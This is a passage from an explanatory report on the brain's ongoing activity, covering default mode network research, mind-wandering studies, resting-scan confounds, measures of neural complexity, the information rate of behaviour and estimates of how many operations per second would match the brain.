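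Brain scanners are too slow to follow such sequences in people, so the human evidence is less direct. *Offline Memory Reprocessing* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2009) identified regions that were more active at rest in people who tended to have more spontaneous thoughts. These regions largely overlapped with the default mode network, and their activity increased further when people went back over material they had memorised. The network is evidently involved in going over memories, but the experiment doesn't establish that ordinary daydreaming strengthens them.

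Raichle has suggested a broader kind of upkeep, in which ongoing activity might rehearse which connections matter. Synapses are always changing, yet people wake up with the same knowledge they had the day before. If ongoing activity helps preserve that knowledge, some of it would be maintenance that a computer with reliably stored weights wouldn't need.

Imagining the future seems to depend on some of the same brain regions as remembering the past. *Patients with hippocampal amnesia cannot imagine new experiences* (Hassabis, Kumaran and colleagues, 2007) reports that when people with damage to both hippocampi were asked to describe imaginary everyday scenes, their descriptions were much poorer than those of healthy people and consisted of fragments that didn't fit together into one place. This is stronger evidence than a scan because it shows what people lose when the tissue is damaged. Raichle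 also cites a stroke patient with damage to part of the default mode network who, after recovering, described a period of having no thoughts at all. That is a single case, and a patient's memory of having had no thoughts is hard to check.

Sam Gilbert of University College London, a critic of resting-state research, ran one of the more careful experiments on thinking about other people. Volunteers worked with information that was either on a screen or only in their heads, while believing they were either alone or collaborating with someone. In the medial prefrontal cortex, the area that distinguished between the screen and the volunteers' own thoughts was as little as five millimetres from the area that responded to thinking about the other person. If Gilbert is right, researchers who see activity in the medial prefrontal cortex during a resting scan can't tell from it whether the person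 is thinking about a friend or watching for the next event.

Raichle argued that the eyes supply too little information to account for what people see, which suggests that ongoing brain activity predicts sensory input. Berkes, Orbán and colleagues (2011) tested a similar idea in *Spontaneous cortical activity reveals hallmarks of an optimal internal model of the environment*. They recorded from the visual cortex of awake ferrets of different ages, both in darkness and while the animals watched films. With age, the patterns that appeared in darkness grew more similar to those evoked by natural scenes, but not to those evoked by artificial images. The ferrets' brains seem to have learned what the world usually looks like and to have kept running through those possibilities when there was nothing to see. Because the result concerns vision in ferrets, applying it to the human default mode network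 is a large extrapolation.

Lastly, some ongoing activity may monitor the body and the surroundings. *Hyperactivity of the default mode network in schizophrenia and free energy* (2022) describes evidence that activity in the lower medial prefrontal cortex rises when something such as low blood sugar upsets the body's internal balance. The 2001 paper proposed that the posterior cingulate and precuneus continuously gather information about the outside world, and possibly about the body, without any decision to attend. In monkeys, neurons there respond to large, bright patterns irrelevant to the animal's task, but hardly at all to small spots of light that the animal is watching. In people, severe damage that reaches this area can produce a kind of tunnel vision in which they see single objects but not the whole scene. Monitoring of this kind would help an animal survive by noticing predators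 it wasn't looking for, and a commuter who notices brake lights while thinking about dinner might be relying on something similar.

### Catching people off task

The simplest way to measure mind-wandering is to ask people what they are thinking about. For *A Wandering Mind Is an Unhappy Mind* (2010), Matthew Killingsworth and Daniel Gilbert used a phone app to ask people at random moments of the day what they were doing and whether they were thinking about something else. The 2,250 adults reported mind-wandering in 46.9% of the samples, and in at least 30% during every activity except making love. The commuting drivers in Burdett's study reported more, at 63%, which makes sense for a dull and familiar trip.

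Raichle had proposed that mind-wandering was one of the default mode network's main functions, and in 2007 Malia Mason and colleagues looked for evidence of this in brain scans. They first established that people's minds wandered more during highly practised tasks than during new ones. They then scanned the same people and found more activity in the network during the practised tasks, especially in those who said their minds wandered most.

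Sam Gilbert and colleagues argued that the extra activity could just as easily reflect watchfulness. In a simple reaction-time task, they had found more activity in the medial prefrontal cortex when people performed better, which would be surprising if the activity reflected mind-wandering. Gilbert added that lying in a scanner for the first time, surrounded by strange noises, is not necessarily relaxing.

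*Spontaneous default network activity reflects behavioral variability independent of mind-wandering* (Kucyi, Esterman and colleagues, 2016) suggests that both sides were partly right. In the experiment, 28 people watched photographs slowly change from one scene into another, about every 1.3 seconds, and pressed a button for cities but not for mountains. The task stopped 36 times so they could rate their attention from 0 (completely on the task) to 100 (completely on something else). Their reaction times were more erratic when their minds had been wandering. Default network activity was higher when their minds wandered, but it was also higher when their responses were steady, and it was highest when they were far off task and still responding steadily. This resembles the simulator experiment by Baldwin and colleagues, in which drivers held their lane slightly better when their thoughts drifted.

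Ratings and reaction times together explained only about 3% of the variation in the default mode network's activity, roughly twice what either explained alone. Most of what the network was doing from minute to minute was something that people couldn't report and that didn't affect their button presses. So its level of activity is a poor way to tell whether someone is daydreaming, and it would be an equally poor test of whether a machine was.

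What people think about in the scanner affects functional connectivity between brain regions. Gonzalez-Castillo, Spurney and colleagues (2026), in *In-scanner thoughts contribute to resting-state functional connectivity*, used 469 resting scans, after each of which people rated statements such as "I thought about other people". The scans fell roughly into two groups, with considerable overlap. People in one group had mostly pleasant thoughts about others, in pictures, while people in the other had more negative thoughts, in words, about themselves and their surroundings. Functional connectivity differed between the groups across much of the brain, although they were similar in age, wakefulness and head movement. Yu, Wong and Billaud (2025), in *Thought contents during rest account for functional connectivity-behavior associations*, argue from 765 scans that differences in thought help explain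 why resting connectivity is related to people's behaviour outside the scanner.

But thoughts probably don't explain most resting brain activity. Gonzalez-Castillo and colleagues also tried to match scans of the same person from different visits, and succeeded 99.8% of the time using connectivity but only 19.9% using the reports of thoughts. A questionnaire with a dozen answers was bound to do worse than thousands of connections. But resting networks also persist under anaesthesia, and together these findings suggest that a person's current thoughts make fairly small changes to a pattern that is there anyway.

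### What else a resting scan picks up

The BOLD signal also varies for reasons that have little to do with what neurons are computing. *A non-neuronal fMRI signal* (Janes, Korponay and colleagues, 2026) describes slow waves in the blood's oxygen and volume that make up a large part of the average signal across the whole brain and can also be detected by a clip on a fingertip. These waves vary with breathing and pupil size, and *Physiological arousal as a predominant source of individual differences* (2026) argues that arousal, meaning how alert or activated the body is, accounts for much of the difference between people's resting networks. Breathing also affects the signal by changing the amount of carbon dioxide in the blood, which widens or narrows blood vessels throughout the brain (*MRI methods for the study of central nervous system involvement*, 2026).

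People also get drowsy in scanners. In *Multimodal state-dependent connectivity analysis of arousal and autonomic centers in the brainstem* (2025), most of the brain's arousal centres had stronger connections with the rest of the brain when people were drowsy than when they were alert. Correcting for breathing and heart rate reduced this difference but didn't remove it, so some of the difference probably comes from neurons. Head movement causes a different error. *Spurious but systematic correlations in functional connectivity MRI networks arise from subject motion* (Power, Barnes and colleagues, 2012) found that small movements make nearby regions look more strongly connected than they are, and distant regions look less strongly connected.

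Resting networks seem to reflect brain activity, at least in part. Raichle's 2010 review describes slow electrical signals, recorded directly from brain tissue, that follow the spontaneous BOLD fluctuations and have similar patterns across the brain in waking and sleep. Blood vessels and breathing can't easily explain these signals. However, anyone who wants to use a resting scan as the target for a machine has to decide how much of the signal comes from brain activity, and there is no agreed way to do that.

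### Why autopilot is not rest

Vatansever, Menon and Stamatakis (2017), in *Default Mode Contributions to Automated Information Processing*, tested whether the default mode network helps people act on what they have already learned. Inside a scanner, 28 people matched cards by colour, shape or number, using feedback on their choices to work out which rule applied. The rule changed after every ten cards. The researchers treated the first five cards under each rule as the learning phase and the last five as the application phase.

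Accuracy rose from 92% while people were learning the rule to 99% while they were applying it, and correct answers came about 130 milliseconds faster. Regions for attention and deliberate control were more active during learning. The default mode network and regions for movement and touch were more active during application. People whose posterior cingulate had stronger connections with the hippocampus and the visual cortex answered faster, but only once they knew the rule. Vatansever and colleagues propose that the default mode network supports an "autopilot" that uses memory to predict what is needed, while control networks provide a "manual mode" for when the predictions fail.

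The difference in activity is weaker evidence than it first appears. Applying a rule is easier than finding one, and the network is usually more active during easier tasks, so it may just have been less suppressed. The link with speed is harder to explain this way, though it is a correlation among 28 people. The bigger problem is that five cards aren't much practice. Someone who worked out a minute ago to sort by colour is still paying attention to the cards, whereas the driver has taken the same road hundreds of times.

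For skills repeated that often, researchers have paid more attention to the basal ganglia, a group of structures deep in the brain that help select and start actions. Jog, Kubota and colleagues (1999), in *Building neural representations of habits*, recorded from the striatum, the main input to the basal ganglia, while rats learned to run a T-shaped maze. As the task became routine, activity shifted towards the beginning and end of the run, as though the brain were treating the whole sequence as a single unit.

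*Lesions of dorsolateral striatum preserve outcome expectancy but disrupt habit formation in instrumental learning* (Yin, Knowlton and Balleine, 2004) provides more direct evidence. The researchers trained rats to press a lever for sugar, then made the sugar unappealing by pairing it with sickness. Healthy rats kept pressing out of habit. Rats with damage to the outer part of the striatum stopped, because their pressing still depended on wanting the sugar. A habit in this strict sense is a response that a situation triggers whether or not the result is still worth having. Many people have set out for the shops on a Saturday and, out of habit, found themselves on the road to work.

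Rest and autopilot share some activity in the default mode network, which is probably why people often treat them as the same state. But a resting person in a scanner has no task, their eyes are usually closed, and their visual areas are less active than normal. The driver's visual cortex is tracking the road, the basal ganglia and cerebellum are presumably choosing and timing small movements, and signals from the eyes are constantly correcting those movements. In the card experiment, people did better on autopilot when the default mode network had stronger connections with the visual cortex, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that the network disengages from the outside world. Nobody seems to have scanned people driving a road they had used for years.

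## How complex the brain's ongoing activity is

Researchers can measure how complex the brain's ongoing activity is without knowing what it is for. Complexity has several meanings, so a recording can be complex in one sense and simple in another. Some researchers count the independent patterns in a recording. Others measure how far they can compress it, or send a pulse into the brain and measure how varied the response is. Still others look only at a person's behaviour and estimate how much information it carries, which is surprisingly little.

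### Counting independent patterns

The dimensionality of a neural recording is how many numbers it takes to describe the neurons' activity at any moment. For a recording of 1,000 neurons, it would be one if their activity all rose and fell together, and 1,000 if each neuron varied independently. It normally falls somewhere in between.

To find it, researchers picture a space with one axis for each neuron. The state of the group at one moment is then a point, and the whole recording is a cloud of points. Principal component analysis finds the direction in which the cloud is widest, then the widest direction at right angles to that one, and so on. It also gives the variance, or spread, of the cloud along each direction. If these variances are λ₁, λ₂ and so on, a common summary is the participation ratio:

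D = (λ₁ + λ₂ + ...)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + ...)

Three equal variances give D = 3, while one large variance and two tiny ones give a value just above 1. Clouds of different shapes can have the same D, as Wang, Mai and colleagues (2025) show with an example in *The geometry and dimensionality of brain-wide activity*. Variances of 7, 7 and 1 give 225/99, or about 2.27, and so do variances of 9, 3 and 3, but the first cloud is a flat disc and the second is shaped more like a cigar.

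Neurons also fluctuate at random, which adds dimensions that are only noise. In an experiment published in 2019, researchers recorded about 11,000 neurons at a time in the visual cortex of mice that were free to run on a floating ball, mostly in darkness. To separate signal from noise, they divided the neurons into two groups and the recording into two halves. They used one half to find patterns in the first group that rose and fell with patterns in the second, then checked whether those patterns still agreed in the other half. Noise that belongs to a single neuron fails this test because nothing in the other group matches it. The strongest pattern was 97% signal, the 50th was about half signal, and the 512th was about 9% signal.

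Some of the signal reflected what the mice were doing. Running speed, pupil size and whisker movements together explained 11% of the variance in the first 128 patterns. Video of their faces explained 21%, which is nearly a third of the variance that wasn't noise. So activity in the visual cortex tracked facial movements, often in the dark, and electrodes recorded similar signals across the forebrain.

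When the researchers showed the mice pictures, the response to each picture was added to the ongoing signal. The two sets of patterns overlapped in only one dimension, roughly an overall rise or fall in firing. If human brains work the same way, the same neurons in a driver's brain carry both the ongoing activity and the response to seeing the road at once.

Something similar seems to be true of practised tasks. Musall, Kaufman and colleagues (2019), in *Single-trial neural dynamics are dominated by richly varied movements*, found that even in animals expert at a task, varied movements accounted for most of the neural activity from one trial to the next. Activity may also be more varied when there is no stimulus. Mazzucato, Fontanini and La Camera (2016), in *Stimuli Reduce the Dimensionality of Cortical Activity*, recorded from the taste region of the cortex in alert rats. Dimensionality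 rose with the number of neurons they included, and significantly faster between trials than during a stimulus.

Rockefeller University's *Innovative microscopy tech answers fundamental questions* describes how Alipasha Vaziri's laboratory recorded a million neurons across the cortex of mice as they ran or groomed themselves. About half of the variance lay in sixteen dimensions, or patterns of activity, related to behaviour. But the number of dimensions kept growing with the number of neurons recorded, up to a million, and more than 90% of them had no link to the animals' spontaneous movements or to sensory input. Vaziri suggests they might reflect internal states such as hunger or motivation, but says that nobody knows.

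That 90% is a share of the dimensions, not of the activity. Most of the extra dimensions are faint, which probably explains a good part of the apparent contradiction with Wang and colleagues, who recorded almost the entire brain of young zebrafish and found that dimensionality levelled off. They used the participation ratio, which gives faint patterns very little weight. If 16 equal patterns share half of the variance and 1,000 equal patterns share the other half, the participation ratio is about 63. Replacing the 1,000 patterns with 10,000 fainter ones raises it only to about 64, although a count of every pattern above the noise would rise roughly tenfold. Wang and colleagues also point out that neighbouring neurons often do similar things, so the count can seem to grow without limit as researchers widen the patch of tissue they sample.

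Perich (2026), in *Dimensionality—neuroscience's red herring?*, argues that such disagreements often come from different definitions. A sheet of paper is two-dimensional, but a paper crane folded from it takes up three dimensions. In one set of recordings from rats, the activity of more than 100 neurons that help the animal keep track of its location occupied about six dimensions, but within those six it stayed on the two-dimensional surface of a doughnut shape. Perich counts at least three valid answers for the number of dimensions and warns against treating any of them as a complete measure of what the neurons compute.

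High dimensionality also doesn't show that the activity contains anything the animal has learned. *A critical initialization for biological neural networks* (2026), from Carsen Stringer's laboratory, compared recordings from mice with a simple simulated network. The network's connections were random, except that the connection from unit A to unit B always equalled the one from B to A. The researchers scaled the connections so that activity neither died out quickly nor grew without limit. The variances of the activity patterns, ranked from largest to smallest, fell off at about the same rate in the mouse recordings as in the random network. Only CA1, a part of the hippocampus, was clearly different, with activity spread over more dimensions. The team's simulations also showed that the method from 2019 exaggerates how quickly the variances fall, and therefore underestimates dimensionality.

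In the published peer review, a referee asked why an adult brain, which has been learning all its life, should resemble an untrained network. The team suggested several possible reasons, including that mice not yet trained on a relevant task may have had no reason to change the wiring inside the network, or that learning may mostly alter the connections into and out of it. They also showed that their random network could do working-memory tasks and hold information for longer than other models. Because random wiring can evidently produce activity that is both complex and useful, it is very hard to tell from the number of dimensions in the resting brain's activity whether the brain is rehearsing its knowledge of the world or just reverberating.

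Nobody has made comparable recordings of thousands of neurons across a resting human brain. The nearest human evidence comes from people looking at pictures. *Universal scale-free representations in human visual cortex* (2025) found that responses to natural scenes involve a very large number of dimensions, which different people share. A driver's ongoing brain activity is probably high-dimensional too, but this is inferred from mice.

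### How far the activity compresses

A file-compression program shortens a file by replacing parts that repeat, so a monotonous signal compresses better than a varied one. In 1976 Abraham Lempel and Jacob Ziv published a way to measure this variety, now known as Lempel-Ziv complexity, which counts the distinct pieces that make up a string of symbols.

To apply it to a brain recording, researchers first turn the signal into 0s and 1s, for instance by writing 1 whenever it is stronger than its own average and 0 otherwise. They then read the string from left to right and make a cut after the shortest piece that hasn't appeared earlier. Here are two strings of 14 digits, with the cuts marked:

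0 · 1 · 010101010101

0 · 1 · 00 · 011 · 101 · 0010

In the first string, everything after the opening 01 only repeats it, so the rest counts as one piece and the total is 3. In the second, the third digit, 0, has appeared before, but 00 hasn't, so the cut comes after 00. The next piece starts with 01, which has also appeared before, and ends at 011, which hasn't. This string has 6 pieces in total. Real recordings are thousands of digits long. Researchers usually divide the count by the count for the same digits in random order, so a score near 1 means the signal is about as varied as a random sequence.

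Michael Schartner, Anil Seth, Adam Barrett and colleagues found that scores on this measure fell as people lost consciousness under the anaesthetic propofol. In epilepsy patients with electrodes implanted in their brains, scores were lower in deep sleep than in waking rest. In REM sleep, when most vivid dreams occur, they were about as high as in waking rest. So a person lying awake with nothing to do scores near the top of the range from anaesthesia to wakefulness.

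Mind-wandering might lower the score slightly. In Baldwin and colleagues' simulator experiment, alpha waves grew stronger just before drivers reported that their minds had wandered, and a stronger regular rhythm should make a recording easier to compress. Any drop is probably small compared with the one under anaesthesia.

This measure gives its highest scores to random noise. A string of coin flips has almost no repeats, and a recording of radio static would score higher than a recording of any brain. A faulty electrode or a twitching scalp muscle could also raise a person's score. The measure can miss real order as well. The binary digits of π look random to a Lempel-Ziv program, although a few lines of code can generate them. When the score falls under anaesthesia, the signal has clearly become more repetitive, but a high score could mean either rich processing or a noisy signal.

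### Echoes of a magnetic pulse

In 2013, Adenauer Casali, Marcello Massimini and colleagues introduced the perturbational complexity index, which deals with much of the noise problem by stimulating the brain and measuring its response. A coil held against the scalp delivers a brief magnetic pulse that activates a small patch of cortex, and electrodes on the scalp record how this activity spreads over about the next 300 milliseconds. The researchers repeat the pulse a hundred times or more and average the recordings, which cancels most activity that the pulse didn't cause.

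Researchers then build a table with a row for each place in the cortex and a column for each moment. An entry is 1 if the response at that place and moment clearly exceeds the activity before the pulse, and 0 otherwise. They compress the table with the Lempel-Ziv method and adjust the result for the proportion of 1s, which gives a number between 0 and 1. In deep sleep, the pulse tends to cause either a strong response that stays where it started or one large wave that is much the same everywhere, and both produce tables that compress well. In an awake brain, different regions respond at different times and affect one another in turn, so the table compresses much less.

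In 2016 Silvia Casarotto and colleagues chose the threshold using 150 people whose state of consciousness they could confirm. These were volunteers who were awake, asleep or anaesthetised, and patients with brain injuries who could communicate. A value of 0.31 separated the conscious from the unconscious without error. The team then tested patients who couldn't communicate. Of 38 in a minimally conscious state, who show slight but definite signs of awareness, 36 (95%) scored above the threshold. So did 9 of 43 patients in a vegetative state, who show no such signs. Those nine may have been conscious without being able to show it, or the index may have been wrong about them, and there was no independent way to check.

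People can score high on the index even when they don't respond. Under ketamine, volunteers were unresponsive but later described vivid dreams, and their scores were as high as when they were awake. The awake volunteers had no task to do, so a high score doesn't require concentration either, and by this measure the brain's activity is fully complex during quiet rest.

But averaging removes only the noise that the pulse doesn't cause. A network with random connections could respond to a pulse in a varied and repeatable way without computing anything useful. A high score shows that a system's parts affect one another in many different ways, so it couldn't show that a machine was doing a driver's thinking.

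Casali and colleagues took the idea for their index from integrated information theory, which Giulio Tononi first proposed in 2004. The theory holds that a system is conscious to the extent that its parts, acting together, have causal effects on one another beyond those they have separately. Its measure of this is written Φ (phi). Only physical causes count, such as those between neurons or transistors, and not the relations that a program describes. Each transistor in an ordinary digital computer directly affects only a few others, whatever program is running, so proponents conclude that even a perfect simulation of a brain would have almost none of the brain's experience, just as a simulated storm makes nothing wet. Functionalists, who hold that a mental state is defined by what it does within a system, reply that thought is more like arithmetic, since a simulated addition is a real addition.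 David Chalmers supports their view with a thought experiment in which surgeons replace someone's neurons one at a time with chips that do exactly the same job. The person's behaviour never changes, so if experience depended on the neurons themselves, it would have to fade or vanish without the person being able to remark on it. Chalmers finds this implausible, but a defender of integrated information theory can accept it, and no experiment has yet decided between the two views.

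### Ten bits per second

By one measure, all this activity produces little behaviour. Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, estimate that people act, perceive and think at about 10 bits per second, while their senses take in about a billion bits per second. A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely.

Their main example is a skilled typist copying a text at 120 words a minute. This is 2 words, or about 10 characters, per second. Each character could in principle carry several bits, but English is so predictable that a reader can often guess the next letter, and Claude Shannon, who founded information theory, estimated that a character carries only about 1 bit. So:

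2 words per second × 5 characters per word × 1 bit per character = 10 bits per second

Differences in how hard the typist strikes the keys don't count towards the information rate, because they don't change the text. Other activities give similar rates. A Rubik's cube has about 4.3 × 10^19 possible arrangements, or 65 bits, and one record-holder studied the cube for 5.5 seconds before solving it blindfolded, a rate of about 12 bits per second. The estimates in the paper's survey range from about 5 bits per second for memorising binary digits to 30–50 for recognising objects, so 10 is a rough order of magnitude.

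A cone, one of the eye's colour-sensitive cells, can transmit about 270 bits per second, so the six million cones in one eye can transmit 1.6 billion. Rounding that to a billion and dividing by the typist's 10 bits per second gives a ratio of 100 million. Much of the reduction happens before signals reach the brain. Zheng and Meister put the capacity of the optic nerve at no more than 100 million bits per second, from a million fibres firing up to 50 times a second at 2 bits per spike. Raichle's figure is lower, at 6 million. But the contrast with the typist's output remains, because a single cortical neuron firing a few times a second can carry about as much information as the typist's whole performance.

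The easiest objection to the estimate is that much of what the brain does never becomes a deliberate choice. The neuroscientist Britton Sauerbrei accepted the low figure for conscious tasks, but told Zimmer (2024) in *The New York Times* that it leaves out the unconscious signals people use to stand, walk or recover from a trip, and that including them would give a vastly higher rate. Sauerbrei and Andrew Pruszynski published a reply making a similar argument in *Nature Neuroscience* in 2025.

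Paradromics, a company that makes brain implants and so has a commercial interest in high data rates, tried to estimate the body's share. It took 14 groups of joints, allowed each 10 positions, and sampled them 10 times a second, which gives about 465 bits per second. This is almost certainly too high, because an elbow's position is very easy to predict from where it was a tenth of a second earlier, and the joints don't move independently. But the general point holds even if the true figure is much lower. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) suggests that much of the complexity of behaviour may lie in the body and the lower levels of control, which a measure of task performance largely ignores.

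Zheng and Meister anticipated part of this objection. They distinguish an "outer" brain, which handles fast signals from the senses and to the muscles, from an "inner" brain, which uses the few bits that decide what a person does. The two sides therefore disagree more about whether the outer brain's work should count as behaviour than about its capacity.

They are more sceptical that people absorb large amounts of information unconsciously. They cite an experiment in which kittens grew up surrounded by vertical stripes. The kittens saw edge orientations within a range of about 40 degrees instead of the usual 180, which changed their visual cortex. But learning that the range had narrowed takes only log₂(180/40), or about 2 bits. This shows that one well-studied kind of unconscious learning needs little information, though other kinds could need more.

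Someone who absorbed 10 bits every second for 100 years would take in about 3 × 10^10 bits, or less than 4 gigabytes. Storing the strength of every synapse at 5 bits each would take about 50 terabytes, more than 10,000 times as much. A brain's knowledge might therefore fit in a far smaller machine than its number of synapses suggests. But an emulation of one particular driver would still have to get the synapses right, since nobody knows how to extract those few gigabytes of knowledge from the wiring.

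For a person on a familiar road, the rate is probably well under 10 bits per second. Zheng and Meister think people need the full rate only in the worst situations, because the world usually changes slowly. As an illustration, a driver who makes one steering correction each second, chosen from eight distinguishable sizes and directions, produces 3 bits per second. A machine could match that output with very little communication between the computer and the car. But the driver's eyes still have to supply enough information to notice a child stepping off the kerb, and the driver has to pick that event out of everything in view.

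Zheng and Meister also claim that people can pursue only one train of thought at a time. Thinking about dinner while steering fits this claim fairly well, despite appearing to contradict it, if practised steering leaves the inner brain mostly free. The driver may also be switching between dinner and the road, since Burdett found that attention to a familiar road comes in brief interruptions to mind-wandering.

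This measure can't assign a rate to mind-wandering. The typist's 10 bits depend on a correct text, which separates meaningful differences from noise, and a daydream has no correct version. Zheng and Meister leave dreaming out of their survey for this reason. So the figure doesn't show that the wandering mind is slow or simple.

The brain may compute a lot to reach a decision that takes only a few bits to write down. A chess program choosing among 32 legal moves produces 5 bits of output, but it may examine millions of positions to make that choice.

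## Estimates of the brain's operations per second

The brain's operations per second have to be estimated indirectly, such as from the brain's parts, its energy supply, or a machine that already does one of its jobs. Behavior alone isn't enough, because an action as small as a driver's slight turn of the wheel doesn't show how much computing the brain did to produce it.

The fullest treatment is Carlsmith's 2020 report. Carlsmith, a philosopher by training, talked to more than 30 experts, most of them neuroscientists, to estimate how many FLOP/s would be enough for a computer to perform any cognitive task a human brain can, given the right software. Carlsmith concluded that 10^15 is more likely than not to be enough, and that there is less than a 10% chance that it takes more than 10^21, a million times as many. Both figures may be too low, because the experts who agreed to talk were probably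 more willing than most to accept low estimates.

Saying that a given number of operations per second is enough to match the brain is a weaker claim than saying that number is necessary. The brain is the only known machine that does everything a brain does, and it may use more operations than it needs.

### Counting the brain's mechanisms

A great deal happens inside a neuron, but it can affect what a person does only if it changes the signals that the neuron sends to other cells. Carlsmith therefore counts the signals and asks how many floating-point operations (FLOP, without the "per second") a computer would need to handle each one:

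synapses × average firing rate × FLOP per synaptic event = FLOP/s

The low and high ends are:

10^14 × 0.1 × 1 = 10^13 FLOP/s

10^15 × 1 × 100 = 10^17 FLOP/s

The firing rates of 0.1 to 1 spike per second come mainly from energy arguments like Lennie's. The range for FLOP per event depends on how much of a synapse's behaviour matters. In the simplest model, each event changes the receiving neuron's voltage by the synaptic weight, which a computer can reproduce with one addition. One study found that a synapse's strength holds about 5 bits of information, so Carlsmith guesses that 8-bit arithmetic would be enough for this addition, compared with the 32 bits of a standard FLOP.

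Channels in the membrane open and close over some 20 milliseconds, so a synapse's effect on a neuron changes over that time, and the shape of this change can influence when the neuron fires. Rahul Sarpeshkar, an electrical engineer, allows 40 FLOP to reproduce it and at least 10 more for learning. Carlsmith raises the allowance to 100 in case something else is missing.

The estimates range from 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP per second, a spread of four factors of ten. Two of these come from uncertainty about how many FLOP each synaptic event is worth, one from the number of synapses and one from the firing rate. Resolving the largest uncertainty would require a better understanding of what the brain's parts do, not more accurate counts of synapses or spikes.

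Older estimates nearly all counted at most a few operations per event, and differed mostly in the firing rates they assumed. Max Tegmark assumed one spike per second and got 10^15. Nick Bostrom, in 1998, assumed 100 per second and got 10^17. Recordings and energy budgets both suggest that an average of 100 per second is far too high, so Bostrom's figure is weak evidence that the brain needs that much computing. An average of 10 per second also seems unlikely, but it would raise the top of Carlsmith's range to 10^18.

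Besides processing synaptic events, a model has to work out when each neuron fires. Carlsmith allows another 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s for this, depending on how detailed the neuron model needs to be. Neurons could require as much computation as synapses, even though synapses outnumber them by a thousand or more to one, because a typical program updates every neuron between a hundred and ten thousand times a second, while an average synapse receives at most one spike a second.

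The computation needed for learning is harder to estimate because nobody knows what rules the brain uses. The simplest candidate rules strengthen or weaken a synapse according to the recent activity of the two neurons it joins, and take perhaps 3 to 5 FLOP per update. The method engineers normally use to train artificial networks roughly doubles the computation needed to run them. More elaborate proposals give each synapse several variables that change at different speeds, so that new memories don't wipe out old ones. These might multiply the computation by 2 to 30. All of these estimates fit within 100 FLOP per event, but Carlsmith counts learning among the largest uncertainties in the calculation.

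Carlsmith's estimate adds nothing for the brain's other signals, on the grounds that they are slower, less precise or rarer than spikes. A nerve ending may have to fire about 400 times to release one packet of a neuropeptide, a chemical messenger that drifts between cells. Glia are about as numerous as neurons, but by one estimate each uses only about 3% as much energy as a neuron. These are reasonable grounds for a guess, but Carlsmith also relies on the fact that neuroscientists don't emphasise these signals, and admits that this may reflect which signals their instruments can detect.

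The total could also be much lower than 10^13. Neurons are noisy, and many of them seem to carry the same information, so a program might treat a group of them as one unit. Carlsmith cites work suggesting that the activity of a local network of thousands of neurons varies along only about ten dimensions. Later recordings of up to a million mouse neurons weaken this argument, though most of the extra dimensions they revealed each accounted for little of the variation.

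In *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes*, a shorter account of the same work, Carlsmith (2020) is more persuaded by arguments that a smaller computing budget would be enough than by arguments that a larger one is necessary. It is also generally easier to argue that a given amount of computing is enough than to prove that less would not be.

### Comparing a brain region with a program

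Another approach is to take a part of the brain whose job a computer can already do, estimate how much computing that job takes, and scale up to the whole brain. The roboticist Hans Moravec did this with the retina, the thin sheet of nerve tissue at the back of the eye that does the first stage of visual processing.

The retina sends its results to the brain along about a million nerve fibres. Moravec assumed that each fibre reports on one small patch of the scene, and that the report says whether the patch contains an edge or some movement. In Moravec's experience with robot vision, a computer needs about 100 calculations to detect an edge or a movement. People can't tell separate images apart if they arrive faster than about ten a second, so ten reports a second should be enough:

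10^6 fibres × 100 calculations × 10 per second = 10^9 calculations per second

The brain weighs about 75,000 times as much as the retina. Moravec rounded this to 100,000 and multiplied it by his estimate of 10^9 calculations per second for the retina, which gives 10^14 for the whole brain.

Moravec's figure for the retina can also be scaled to the brain by number of neurons, energy use or number of synapses instead of weight. The brain has 1,000 to 10,000 times as many neurons as the retina, uses about 4,000 times as much energy, and has 100,000 to a million times as many synapses. These ratios give estimates for the brain of 10^12 to 10^15 operations per second. Moravec preferred weight and volume because retinal neurons are unusually small and tightly packed. Anders Sandberg, who wrote the 2008 roadmap for brain emulation with Bostrom, objected that the two tissues are too different to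 compare by volume, and preferred to count neurons.

The retina also does more than Moravec allowed for. It can anticipate where a moving object is going, signal that an expected flash failed to appear, adjust to changes in light, and suppress its output while the eye jumps from one point to another. More recently, researchers have tried to capture all this with artificial neural networks that predict the spikes an animal's retinal cells send in response to natural images. Carlsmith estimates that these networks need 10^7 to 10^8 FLOP/s for each output cell, or 10^13 to 10^14 for the whole retina, which is 10,000 to 100,000 times Moravec's figure. Scaling this up gives 10^16 to 10^20 FLOP/s for the brain.

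The extra tasks probably don't explain a gap that large. Some of it may be wasted computation, since the researchers who built these networks weren't trying to make them small. Some of it also arises because the two calculations are for different things. Moravec estimated the computation needed to find edges and movement in a scene, while the networks predict a particular cell's spikes. A robot could find the edges without reproducing the retina's spikes.

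Carlsmith also tries the visual cortex, using a program that sorts photographs into 1,000 categories about as accurately as people do. It needs 10^9 FLOP per image. People can recognise around ten images a second, so keeping up with them takes 10^10 FLOP/s. But the program is more easily fooled than a person, and it knows far fewer categories, so Carlsmith multiplies by 100 to make up the difference. If recognising images uses 1% of the visual cortex's capacity, and the visual cortex has 1 to 10% of the brain's neurons, then the task uses 0.01 to 0.1% of the brain:

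10^12 / 0.001 = 10^15 FLOP/s

10^12 / 0.0001 = 10^16 FLOP/s

The result is close to the count of synaptic events, but Carlsmith describes its two crucial inputs, the factor of 100 and the 1%, as made up. It isn't clear that the 1% has a right value, because an image classifier may not correspond to any definite share of the visual cortex.

Eric Drexler made similar comparisons with speech recognition and translation, and concluded that 10^15 FLOP/s exceeds the brain's basic functional capacity. The speech recogniser used 10^9 FLOP/s, and Drexler assumed that the equivalent work occupies at least 0.1% of the brain, which puts the whole brain at no more than 10^12 FLOP/s. This estimate depends on the assumed share as much as Carlsmith's does, and nobody knows how to measure that share.

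### The physical limit on computing per joule

Physics sets a minimum energy cost for erasing information. If a memory cell could hold either a 0 or a 1, and a computer resets it to 0 regardless, the number of states the cell might be in has halved. The second law of thermodynamics doesn't allow the total number of possible states in the world to shrink, so the lost possibilities have to turn up in the surroundings, as heat. This is Landauer's principle. The minimum heat per erased bit is

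E = k × T × ln 2

where k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10^-23 joules per kelvin, and T is the temperature in kelvin. The brain runs at about 310 K, so erasing a bit costs at least 3 × 10^-21 joules. On 20 watts, or 20 joules a second, it can therefore erase at most

20 / (3 × 10^-21) ≈ 7 × 10^21 bits per second

An ordinary FLOP takes in two numbers and puts out one, so it erases at least one number's worth of bits. With 8-bit numbers, a perfectly efficient computer running on the brain's power could do about 9 × 10^20 FLOP/s. Multiplication circuits in actual use erase about 512 bits for each 8-bit multiplication, which would lower the limit to about 10^19 FLOP/s.

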